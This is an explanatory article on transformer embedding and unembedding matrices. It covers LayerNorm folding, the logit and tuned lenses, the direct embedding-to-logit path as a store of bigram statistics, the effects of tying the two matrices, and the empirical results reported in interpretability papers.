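# Embedding, unembedding and the direct path in transformers

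## The parts of the model and the notation

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary. Systems such as the GPT series use the decoder-only form of the transformer, a stack of layers in which each position of the text can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. At either end of the stack sits a large matrix of learned numbers. The embedding matrix, W_E, turns each incoming token into a vector. The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the vector that comes out of the last layer into one score per token in the vocabulary. (Engineers often call W_U the output matrix or the LM head.)

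Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer such networks, as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced much of their shared notation. The models in that paper are toy attention-only models with at most two layers, but the algebra of embedding and unembedding also applies to full-size models.

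The usual example for concrete sizes is GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). It has 12 layers, a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens and vectors of d = 768 numbers. It is tiny by 2026 standards, but its weights are public and much interpretability work has used it.

### From token to probabilities

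A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are not always whole words. Tokenizers typically merge a space into the start of the next word, so " Ralph" with its space can be one token while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph" (an example from Elhage and colleagues).

The token with number j in the vocabulary is represented by a vector t of length V, with a 1 in place j and zeros everywhere else. W_E has d rows and V columns, so the product W_E t is column j of W_E. In practice, the computer looks up that column instead of doing the multiplication. In GPT-2 Small, W_E holds 768 × 50,257 numbers, or about 38.6 million. GPT-2 then adds a position embedding, a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. Many later models instead add position information inside the attention heads, as rotary embeddings do, so the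 token's column of W_E is the only input at this step.

The resulting vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector of d numbers at each position of the text. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer made up of several heads and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network. Both parts compute something from the current vector and add their result to it:

x after attention = x + (sum of the head outputs)

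x after the MLP = x after attention + (MLP output)

A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Because components only add to the stream, information stays there until a later component adds a vector that cancels it. At the end of GPT-2 Small, the stream's vector is therefore the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and a few constant bias terms. Most circuit analysis depends on this sum, because it lets researchers trace each term to the logits separately.

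The final vector x passes through one last normalisation, LayerNorm (written LN), and then through W_U, which has V rows and d columns:

z = W_U LN(x)

Row i of W_U is the unembedding vector of token i. Its dot product with LN(x) is z_i, the logit of that token. The softmax function turns the V logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Each column of W_E corresponds to a current token, and each row of W_U to a possible next token. Any product with W_U on the left and W_E on the right, the shortest being W_U W_E, therefore has a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. Code often stores the transposes of both matrices and multiplies them by row vectors on the left, which changes how the formulas look but not the computation. The designers of each model choose whether W_U is a separate matrix or the transpose of W_E.

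One property of the softmax matters all through the analysis of W_U. Add the same constant c to every logit, and each exponential picks up the same factor exp(c), which cancels:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ_k exp(z_k + c) = exp(c) exp(z_i) / (exp(c) Σ_k exp(z_k)) = p_i

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 100 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference z_i − z_k is the logarithm of p_i / p_k. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 does change the probabilities, to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The prediction becomes more confident, but the tokens stay in the same order.

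If a write raises all 50,257 logits by the same amount, that increase does not affect the prediction, however large it is. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from every row of W_U therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all logits at a position by the same amount. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, centre W_U in this way before they analyse it. This step is common because without it, a component can look as if it promotes every token at once.

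### Neurons and attention heads

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the normalised vector x by a matrix W_in, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each number that comes out, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W_out:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

In GPT-2, σ is the GeLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative inputs to nearly zero. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, four times d.

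A neuron has two sets of weights. Its input weights are its row of W_in. The neuron's activation n is the dot product of this row with x, plus a bias, passed through σ. Its output weights, w_out, are its column of W_out. The neuron adds n × w_out to the residual stream, so it always writes along the same line, and only the amount varies. The product W_U w_out gives the direct effect of one unit of activation on each token's logit, up to the scale that LayerNorm applies. A neuron in the last layer affects the output only through this direct effect and its influence on that scale. An earlier neuron can also affect the logits through later layers, which read what it writes. Researchers label neurons by layer and index, counting layers from 0, so neuron 11.2378 is in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

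An attention head moves information from one position to another. Three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the normalised vector at each position into a query, a key and a value, each of only 64 numbers in GPT-2 Small. The head scores an earlier position j from the current position i by the dot product of query i with key j, divided by the square root of 64. A softmax over all positions up to i turns the scores into weights A_ij that sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies by W_O to get back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the stream at position i. Leaving out biases, one can group the four matrices into two pairs:

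score of j from i = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √64, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

write at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

The QK part determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV part determines what the head outputs when it attends to them. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the head's output is a linear function of its input vectors. Placing the OV part between the unembedding and embedding matrices gives W_U W_OV W_E, a V-by-V table. Each token's column lists what attending to that token would add to each logit, provided the head's input is the plain embedding.

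Most textbooks describe attention as stacking the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, so the product becomes a sum with one term per head. The stacked version runs faster, but only the sum clearly shows what a single head writes.

| Symbol | What it does | Shape | In GPT-2 Small |
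|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | current token to vector | d by V | 768 by 50,257 |
| W_U | final vector to logits | V by d | 50,257 by 768 |
| W_in | stream to neurons | neurons by d | 3,072 by 768 |
| W_out | neurons to stream | d by neurons | 768 by 3,072 |
| W_QK | where a head looks | d by d | 768 by 768 |
| W_OV | what a head writes | d by d | 768 by 768 |

### LayerNorm and folding

LayerNorm complicates this picture a little. In GPT-2 and most later models, every component that reads from the residual stream reads a normalised copy of the vector, and W_U does too. The normalisation has two steps. The first centres the vector by subtracting the mean of its d entries from each of them, and rescales it by dividing by their standard deviation. The second multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. With γ for the gains, β for the biases and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

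x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / s(x), where s(x) = √(Var(x) + ε)

LN(x) = γ ⊙ x̂ + β

The small constant ε only guards against division by zero.

Nearly all of this is linear. Subtracting the mean removes the component of x along one fixed direction, the vector of all ones, so GPT-2 Small has in effect 767 usable dimensions and not 768. The gain and bias are the same for every input, which means that one can multiply them into whatever matrix comes next. For the unembedding,

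W_U LN(x) = (W_U diag(γ)) x̂ + W_U β

Folding replaces W_U with W_U diag(γ), which is W_U with each column multiplied by the matching gain, and adds W_U β, a fixed offset for each token that is the same in every context. This changes no output, and it removes the need to decide whether a number belongs to the normalisation or to the matrix that follows it. When researchers report a property of "the unembedding matrix", they often mean the folded and centred version. The same method works for W_in and for the query, key and value matrices. Where only the token embedding feeds the first attention layer, one can also apply that layer's LayerNorm to every column of W_E in advance.

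Folding leaves the division by s(x), which depends on the input. At a given position, s(x) is a single number that divides every term of the sum, so it doesn't change the relative contributions of heads and neurons to the logits. But s(x) is computed from the whole vector, so a component that makes the final vector longer shrinks the contribution of every other component, whatever its own effect on particular logits. Elhage and colleagues treat the scale as a variable weight on all paths through that LayerNorm, and note that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. According to the *further comments* of TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of analysis, one can mostly treat the scale as a constant, except when the circuit under study makes up a good fraction of the vector's length.

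According to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, practically all large transformer language models use either LayerNorm or the similar RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting their mean, so it doesn't remove the component along the all-ones direction. It normally has a gain and no bias, and the gain can be folded into the next weight matrix as before.

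### Measures and tools

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. W_U has 50,257 rows but 768 columns, so its rank is at most 768. A head's W_OV is 768 by 768, but it reduces its input to 64 numbers before mapping it back to 768, so its rank is at most 64.

The singular values of W_U give more detail than its rank, which is the number of them above zero. The singular value decomposition of W_U gives 768 mutually perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value equal to the factor by which W_U stretches a vector along it. Directions with tiny singular values, which W_U maps to almost nothing, form the near-null space of the unembedding.

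Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors with opposite directions.

KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution q departs from a reference distribution p. Its formula is Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i), which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric. If p is the first three-token distribution above and q is the sharper one, the divergence is 0.16 (using natural logarithms), and swapping them gives 0.12.

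Ablation means removing a component's output to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts. For a neuron with activation n and average activation n̄, mean ablation adds (n̄ − n) × w_out to the stream. The average is often the better replacement because later layers may depend on the component's usual output as if it were a constant, and zero ablation would remove that too.

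The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final LayerNorm and unembedding to the residual stream x_l after layer l. The result, W_U LN(x_l), is what the model would output if all later layers added nothing to the stream. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls these values "pseudo-logits". The final LayerNorm is needed because, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) points out, training fits W_U to the normalised stream and not to the raw one.

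The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compute W_U LN(A_l x_l + b_l), where A_l is a learned d-by-d matrix and b_l a learned vector. The vector stands in for what the later layers add on average. The matrix is included because layer l may represent the same information along different directions from the last layer. Belrose and colleagues train only A_l and b_l, starting from the identity matrix and the zero vector, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the true next token, so the lens would not reduce its loss by learning facts about text that the model lacks.

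## The direct path from embedding to logits

A transformer with all its layers removed still has an embedding matrix and an unembedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this a zero-layer transformer. It looks up the current token's column of W_E and multiplies it by W_U. Leaving LayerNorm and position vectors aside for the moment, its logits are

z = W_U W_E t = T t, with T = W_U W_E

The entry T_ij of this V-by-V table is the dot product of token i's unembedding vector with token j's embedding vector. It is the logit for token i coming next when the current token is j. The model can't look at earlier tokens, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow each token.

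### Why the best table holds bigram statistics

Let P(i | j) be the share of token j's occurrences in the training text that token i follows, and let q(i | j) be the probability the model gives to i after j. The average loss at positions where the current token is j is

L_j = −Σ_i P(i | j) log q(i | j), where q(i | j) = exp(T_ij) / Σ_k exp(T_kj)

Its derivative with respect to one entry of the table has a simple form:

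∂L_j / ∂T_ij = q(i | j) − P(i | j)

Training therefore raises T_ij while the model gives i too little probability after j, and lowers it in the opposite case. If every entry is free to move, the process settles where q equals P for every i, which means

T_ij = log P(i | j) + c_j

The constant c_j can take any value, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" 90% of the time and "Hussein" follows it 2% of the time. The two logits in the "Barack" column should then differ by log(0.90 / 0.02), or about 3.8, whatever their absolute values.

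Elhage and colleagues write that the best W_U W_E approximates the bigram log-likelihood. The match can't be exact, because a pair that never occurs has a log-probability of minus infinity and the entries of W_U W_E are finite. In GPT-2 Small, W_U W_E would also have about 2.5 billion entries, while W_U and W_E together hold at most 77 million numbers, so training can't set the entries independently.

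They point to an older result about word vectors as a parallel. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), analysed the training method behind word2vec, a popular program for turning words into vectors. The method learns two vectors for each word, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a context near other words. It trains the dot product x of a word vector and a context vector to tell real pairs from pairs with a randomly drawn context, using k random pairs for each real one. For a word w and a context c, the part of the objective that depends on x is

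#(w,c) log σ(x) + k × #(w) #(c) / |D| × log σ(−x)

Here # counts occurrences, |D| is the total number of pairs, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = log( #(w,c) |D| / (#(w) #(c)) ) − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than by chance. The two sets of word vectors are thus factors of a large table of PMI values, although the training objective is not defined in terms of that table. For a related method, noise-contrastive estimation, Levy and Goldberg obtain x = log P(w | c) − log k. This result more closely parallels the zero-layer transformer, where the current token corresponds to the context and the free constant corresponds to −log k.

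The PMI version is also relevant, because log P(i | j) is the PMI of the pair plus log P(i), the log-frequency of the next token. If another part of the model adds log P(i) to each logit, the table only needs to hold the PMI. In GPT-2, the fixed offset W_U β from the final LayerNorm can supply log P(i).

Levy and Goldberg derive these optima by assuming that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to vary independently. With fewer dimensions, the fit favours frequent pairs, because errors on them affect the objective more. On English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and one random pair for each real one, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% at 100 dimensions and by 7.4% at 1,000. The zero-layer transformer makes a similar compromise, because its loss weights column j in proportion to how often token j occurs.

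### The same term in deeper models

Adding layers doesn't remove the product W_U W_E. The token's embedding is still one part of the final residual stream, and W_U acts on each part separately. For a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, the logits at position n are

z_n = W_U W_E t_n + Σ_h Σ_m A^h_nm W_U W^h_OV W_E t_m

where h runs over the heads and m over the positions up to n. The first term is the direct path. It contains no attention weight, so nothing about other positions can enter it, and it adds the same column of T whenever the same token comes up (apart from the final LayerNorm's scale). MLPs and further layers add more terms to the sum and leave this one in place.

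Its best value does change, though. Hold the other paths fixed and adjust only T. The derivative is now an average over all the contexts in which token j occurs, and it is zero when

average of q(i | context) over positions where the current token is j = P(i | j)

The direct path now only has to correct the average error that the other paths leave, rather than produce the bigram probabilities by itself. Suppose the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" should be 8 above a typical token's, and an MLP that detects first names already raises the logits of all surnames by 3. The direct path then needs to add the remaining 5. If the MLP had also learned this particular name, the direct path would not need to add anything.

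Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path term in deeper models as "a kind of 'residual'". It often seems to help with bigrams that general grammatical rules don't cover, and their example is "Barack" followed by "Obama". The model therefore has to store the pair somewhere, and a table indexed by the current token is a simple place for it.

This makes T harder to interpret in a trained model than in the zero-layer case. An entry can be small even if the model has learned the bigram, because the first MLP and any head that attends to its own position also read the current token and may encode the same bigram. The data constrain the sum of these paths, but not how much each one contributes.

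### Why the unembedding is not an inverse

The name "unembedding" suggests a matrix that undoes the embedding, turning each vector back into the token it came from. If W_U did this, T would be close to the identity matrix, and the direct path would predict that every token repeats itself. In ordinary text, tokens rarely do. (An exact inverse is impossible in any case when V is larger than d.)

Two tokens and two dimensions are enough to show what the matrices do instead. Let the embeddings be (1, 0) for "Barack" and (0, 1) for "Obama", and let the unembeddings be (0, −2) for "Barack" and (4, 0) for "Obama". The four dot products are:

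| | After "Barack" | After "Obama" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Barack" | 0 | −2 |
| Logit of "Obama" | 4 | 0 |

If these were the only tokens in the vocabulary, the model would give "Obama" a probability of 0.98 after "Barack", but "Barack" only 0.12 after "Obama". The unembedding vector of "Obama" points in the direction of the embedding of "Barack" because "Barack" should raise the logit of "Obama". Each token's embedding and unembedding are perpendicular, so neither token raises its own logit. A token's embedding determines what the model predicts after it, while its unembedding determines which tokens the model predicts it after, so the two vectors don't need to match.

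*Representational Capacity* (2026) compares each token's embedding with its own unembedding in several untied models and finds the two vectors largely orthogonal. This is evidence that the unembedding is not an inverse of the embedding, but it leaves their actual relation mostly unknown, because two random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. With 768 dimensions, their cosine similarity typically has a magnitude of about 0.04.

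Elhage and colleagues looked for the main directions of variation in all the embedding and unembedding vectors together, and found some that both sets use and some that only one uses. Directions used by only one set contribute nothing to W_U W_E, so the direct path depends only on the shared ones. In models with large d, both sets of vectors also lie mostly within a small fraction of the available dimensions.

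### What tying does to the table

Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which saves parameters. In the two-token example, the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" is then the dot product of the two tokens' vectors. The logit of "Barack" after "Obama" is the same dot product, so the model cannot set one to 4 and the other to −2.

In general, with W_U equal to the transpose of W_E, and e_i the vector of token i,

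T = W_Eᵀ W_E, so T_ij = e_i · e_j = T_ji

Mathematicians call a table of dot products within one set of vectors a Gram matrix. It is symmetric, and its diagonal entry T_ii is the squared length of e_i, which is never negative.

If all the vectors have the same length r, then T_ij is r² times the cosine of the angle between e_i and e_j, which cannot exceed r². The largest logit in each column is therefore the one on the diagonal. Whatever the current token is, the direct path favours repeating it. Unequal lengths relax this for single tokens, because a long vector nearby can have a larger dot product with e_j than e_j has with itself. But they don't remove it. The squared distance between e_A and e_B is never negative, so T_AA + T_BB is at least 2 T_AB, and for the probabilities of the zero-layer model this means

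q(A | A) q(B | B) ≥ q(B | A) q(A | B)

English often breaks this rule. For example, "it is" and "is it" are both common, while "it it" and "is is" are rare. A tied zero-layer model cannot make both orders likely without also making at least one of the repetitions likely.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe the same bias in *Copy Suppression*, their study of an attention head in GPT-2 Small. One of their three speculative theories is that heads which lower the logits of tokens already in the context might form partly to counteract this bias. They also report that function words such as "of" and "the" tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than the model's average token. This makes their diagonal entries smaller, so the direct path pushes less towards repeating them.

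### Why a tied zero-layer model is reversible

The symmetry also limits which sequences the model can produce. A zero-layer model that generates text by sampling is a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. Let Z_j = Σ_k exp(T_kj) be the sum in the softmax for current token j, and give each token the weight π_j = Z_j / Σ_k Z_k. Then

π_j q(i | j) = exp(T_ij) / Σ_k Z_k = exp(T_ji) / Σ_k Z_k = π_i q(j | i)

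Summing over j gives Σ_j π_j q(i | j) = π_i, so a step of the chain leaves these weights unchanged. They are its stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends on each token. This distribution is unique because the softmax gives every transition a positive probability. In the equation before summing, the left side is then the long-run frequency of the pair "j i", and the right side is the frequency of "i j". A chain with this property is called reversible, because a long sample from it has the same statistics read forwards or backwards. So a tied zero-layer model that generates "Barack Obama" a million times will also generate "Obama Barack" about a million times.

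With only two tokens, reversibility rules out nothing, because a sequence that moves from A to B has to move back before it can do so again. The two-token example therefore fails under tying only because of the diagonal inequality. With three tokens, both limits apply. Suppose A usually leads to B, B to C and C back to A, with probability 0.8 for the forward step and 0.1 each for repeating the token and stepping backwards. An untied model can match this exactly, with a loss of 0.64 nats per token (the entropy of the process). Symmetry forces a tied model to treat forward and backward steps alike. If that were the only limit, its best option would be 0.45 for each and 0.1 for repetition, at a loss of 0.95. But the diagonal inequality also prevents it from making repetition less likely than the other two. The best tied model therefore gives all three tokens a probability of one third, at a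 loss of 1.10. This is no better than guessing uniformly, and extra dimensions would not help.

### How LayerNorm and position vectors loosen the symmetry

GPT-2 has a LayerNorm between the residual stream and W_U, and this changes the argument in several ways. Write Γ for the diagonal matrix of gains, β for the bias, 1 for the vector of ones, and m_j and s_j for the mean and standard deviation of the entries of e_j. In a tied zero-layer model with this LayerNorm, the table becomes

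T_ij = e_iᵀ Γ (e_j − m_j 1) / s_j + e_iᵀ β

The bias adds a fixed offset b_i to the logit of each possible next token i. This can make common tokens likely after any token, but the chain stays reversible because multiplying each π_j by exp(b_j) and rescaling restores the balance between "A B" and "B A". The offsets also cancel in the inequality between repetitions and swaps.

The gain alone doesn't break the symmetry either, since e_iᵀ Γ e_j equals e_jᵀ Γ e_i. If all gains are positive, the result is still a Gram matrix, now of the embedding vectors with each entry multiplied by the square root of its gain. A negative gain would keep the symmetry but could make diagonal entries negative.

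Centring subtracts m_j (e_iᵀ Γ 1) from the score. This term is the product of one number that depends on the current token and one that depends on the next. It is generally not symmetric, but it becomes symmetric if all gains are equal and vanishes if the embeddings already have mean zero. Even when it breaks the symmetry, it cannot correct each of billions of token pairs separately, because it is only a product of two such numbers.

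The scale matters more. It divides each column of the table by a different number, so T_ij and T_ji can differ. For mean-zero embeddings and equal gains g, the score before the bias simplifies to

T_ij = g √d × |e_i| × cos(angle between e_i and e_j)

The score no longer depends on the length of the current token's vector, but it still depends on the length of the next token's vector. If the vector of "Obama" is twice as long as that of "Barack", the score from "Barack" to "Obama" is twice the score from "Obama" to "Barack". The chain is no longer reversible in general. But the two scores still have the same sign, and the inequality between repetitions and swaps still holds for positive g, because |e_A| + |e_B| is at least (|e_A| + |e_B|) times the cosine.

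Analyses of the unembedding often hold the scale constant. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), for instance, fixes it at its original value so that changes in the logits are a linear function of changes in the normalised vector. This works for a change at a single position, but it would hide the effect here, which comes from differences in scale between current tokens.

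GPT-2's position vectors also reach the unembedding. They add a position-dependent offset to each next token's logit and change s_j. The table then differs between positions, so the text no longer comes from one fixed chain, and the result about equal frequencies doesn't strictly apply. But apart from the scale, the offset is the same for every current token, so it can't encode that "Obama" follows "Barack". A full model can overcome the symmetry more effectively with its first MLP, which can replace the token's vector with a different one before it reaches W_U.

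### How much the direct path contributes in trained models

Elhage and colleagues isolated the direct path in an attention-only model by saving the attention weights from a normal run, then running the model again with those weights frozen and every head's output replaced by zeros. The loss of this second run is the loss of the direct path alone. Further runs add the paths through one head, then those through two. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads made little difference to the loss, so they recommend focusing on the direct path and the individual heads. However, the direct path has a much larger role in a toy model without MLPs than in a full-size model, where MLPs also process the current token.

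Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, measured how closely the direct path matches bigram statistics in ordinary transformers. They kept the trained embedding, unembedding and LayerNorm parameters and set all others to zero, which leaves only the direct path. They then computed the surprisal of each next token (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it) in English web text, and correlated these values with surprisals from real bigram statistics. They tested two models from Pythia, an openly released family with untied embedding and unembedding matrices, and a retrained copy of GPT-2 Small.

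| Model | Direct path alone | With a learned linear map between the matrices | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 Small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.680 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the surprisals rise and fall exactly with those of a bigram model. Chang and Bergen conclude that the trained matrices do not recreate the bigram table of a zero-layer transformer. This is expected if the direct path supplies only what the other paths do not. The full models don't score near 1 either, but that is because they use the rest of the context, so their predictions differ from a bigram model's.

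Even the correlation of 0.680 may overstate how closely the direct path matches the bigram model. Common tokens have low surprisal under almost any sensible model, so a model based only on token frequency would also correlate with the bigram model to some degree. Correlation also doesn't change if every surprisal is too high by the same amount, so a direct path that wrongly assigned most of its probability to repeating the current token could still score well.

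For the middle column, Chang and Bergen place a d-by-d matrix M between the two matrices, so that the product becomes W_U M W_E. They had trained a small subnetwork of the same model to predict bigrams, and they fitted M to map the embeddings to that subnetwork's final vectors. For Pythia 1B and the retrained GPT-2 Small, the correlation rises above 0.9. Much of the information about which token comes next is evidently in the embeddings already, but along directions that W_U doesn't map to the right logits. M can move that information to directions that W_U maps correctly. M also need not be symmetric, so with it even a tied model can score "A B" differently from "B A".

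The tuned lens uses the same kind of learned map. Such a map can produce good bigram predictions from the bare embeddings, before any layer has run. Chang and Bergen therefore warn that a tuned lens may find "intermediate predictions" that the model never makes.

McDougall and colleagues removed the direct path in GPT-2 Small by subtracting the token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP wrote its output. The MLP still read the embedding as usual. On 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The subtraction also kept every later layer from reading the raw embedding, so the small change may be the net result of helpful and harmful effects. Still, a large useful contribution from the direct path seems unlikely in this model, unless another effect of the subtraction offset the harm of removing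 it.

### A separate table for bigrams

Some models give bigrams a table of their own. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, only about one in a thousand being nonzero in the sparsest. With so few connections per neuron, they could trace small circuits by hand. The models learn from Python code, and their embedding and unembedding matrices are untied and sparse as well. Alongside the usual layers, each model has one dense V-by-V matrix, and the model adds the current token's entries from it to the final logits:

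z = W_U RMSNorm(x) + B t

B has the same role as W_U W_E but is not factored through d dimensions, so training can set each entry independently. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse weights would not have to store bigram frequencies, which would take up space in the MLPs and attention layers. Such a table is easy to interpret even though it is dense, and they report that it improves the loss.

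They describe the contents of B as prior log-probabilities of bigrams. But B is trained together with the rest of the model, so, like the direct path, it should hold only what the other parts don't already contribute. The table also doesn't complicate the circuits they study. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the two versions of each prompt differ only in that opening mark. The current token is the same in both, so B adds the same logits to both, and any difference between the outputs must come from the sparse part of the network. The drawback is size, since a dense table for GPT-2's vocabulary would hold about 65 times as many numbers as GPT-2's embedding matrix.

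## One shared matrix or two

The choice between one matrix and two is older than the transformer. A few early neural language models shared a matrix without testing what difference it made. In 2016 two groups independently proposed setting W_U = W_Eᵀ as an improvement. Both groups tested it on recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a hidden vector forward. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.

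### The original case for tying

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, trained recurrent networks with two LSTM layers on the Penn Treebank, which has fewer than a million training words. Tying cut their large model from 66 million parameters to 51 million and its test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3, but raised its perplexity on the training text from 37.8 to 48.5. The untied model had fit its training text more closely but predicted new text less well, so tying helped by reducing overfitting. On a set of film reviews, however, tying alone made the small model's test perplexity slightly worse, raising it from 94.3 to 94.8.

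Press and Wolf also worked out how each matrix learns. At one position, let x be the final vector, p_k the probability that the model gives to token k, and y_k equal to 1 for the true next token and 0 for all others. Then

gradient of the loss for row k of W_U = (p_k − y_k) x

Each position updates every row of W_U but only the current token's column of W_E. A tied vector therefore receives output-type updates at every position and input-type updates only where its token occurs, so Press and Wolf expected the tied matrix to be more like an untied output matrix than an untied input matrix. They computed the similarity of many word pairs in each matrix and correlated the results. In the large model, the tied matrix had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the untied output matrix and 0.45 with the untied input matrix. The correlation between the two untied matrices was 0.16.

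Tying the two matrices made word2vec worse, lowering its correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.30 to 0.17 on one benchmark. Word2vec has no layers between its two matrices, and a word rarely occurs next to itself, so a shared vector must have a small dot product with itself and therefore must be short. Press and Wolf argue that the LSTM layers of a language model remove this problem by separating the vector's input and output roles.

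Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, tried to derive tying from theory. The ordinary loss gives the model no credit for predicting a near-synonym of the true next word. They added a second loss term, whose target spreads probability over words with embeddings similar to that of the true next word. If e is the true word's embedding, the target is softmax(W_Eᵀ e / τ), where a larger temperature τ makes the distribution flatter. The model's own logits get the same division by τ. For large τ, exp(a/τ) is close to 1 + a/τ, and matching the two distributions comes down to matching their logits:

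W_U x = W_Eᵀ e

Suppose the model achieves this on every training example, and the vectors x span all d dimensions. The columns of W_U then span the same space as the columns of W_Eᵀ, so W_U = W_Eᵀ A for some d-by-d matrix A. The rest of the network can learn to output A x instead of x, so the model can use W_Eᵀ as the output matrix and still produce the same logits.

Inan and colleagues tested this on a small LSTM, using a distance that is 0 for identical spaces and 1 for perpendicular ones. The distance fell to about 0.06 when they trained on the added term alone, but stayed at almost 1, roughly what two unrelated spaces would give, when they trained on the ordinary loss alone. The derivation therefore supports tying mainly for a loss that language models don't normally use. The perplexity results are better evidence for tying, because tying alone, with the ordinary loss, improved every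 network they tried, for example from 72.6 to 69.0 for the largest one on the Penn Treebank. But these corpora had one or two million words, which a model with tens of millions of parameters easily overfits. A regulariser such as tying is much less useful for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### What tying assumes about language

Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, asked for what kind of data one set of vectors can serve as both embeddings and unembeddings. They call two tokens semantically equivalent if swapping one for the other in any context leaves the model's best prediction for the missing word unchanged. They call them conditionally equivalent if every context makes them equally probable. The distributional hypothesis is the old idea in linguistics that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts.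 Bertolotti and Cazzola formalise it as the claim that tokens are semantically equivalent exactly when they are conditionally equivalent.

Their result for the output side has a short proof. If a perfect model gives u and v the same probability after every context, their logits are also equal, so (w_u − w_v) · x = 0 for every final vector x, where w_u and w_v are their unembedding vectors. If the final vectors span all d dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so w_u = w_v.

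The argument for the input side is weaker. For a network with a single attention layer, Bertolotti and Cazzola bound the distance between the embeddings of two semantically equivalent tokens. But the bound is always at least twice the length of the longer embedding, and by the triangle inequality any two vectors are at least that close, so the bound doesn't show that the embeddings are similar. There is still the intuition that it is useful for a network to give the same embedding to tokens it should treat alike.

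The words "a" and "an" show how the two roles can conflict. They occur in much the same places, so their unembedding vectors should be similar, but different words follow them, so their embeddings should differ. Bertolotti and Cazzola construct the opposite case with binary strings in which the digit 0 has two spellings, one nine times as common as the other. The two spellings should share an embedding because they mean the same thing, but they can't share an unembedding vector because their probabilities differ.

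This second conflict is milder than it looks. A constant ratio of nine requires a constant logit difference of log 9, or about 2.2, and a small difference between the two vectors can produce it if all final vectors share a common component. Layers can also separate tokens that enter with similar vectors. The distributional hypothesis is probably best read as describing when tying does no harm, and a transformer can tolerate sizable departures from it.

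### Parameter counts and current practice

Tying saves V × d parameters. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² (4d² for attention and 8d² for the MLP), so with L layers the ratio of embedding parameters to layer parameters in an untied model is

2Vd / 12Ld² = V / (6Ld)

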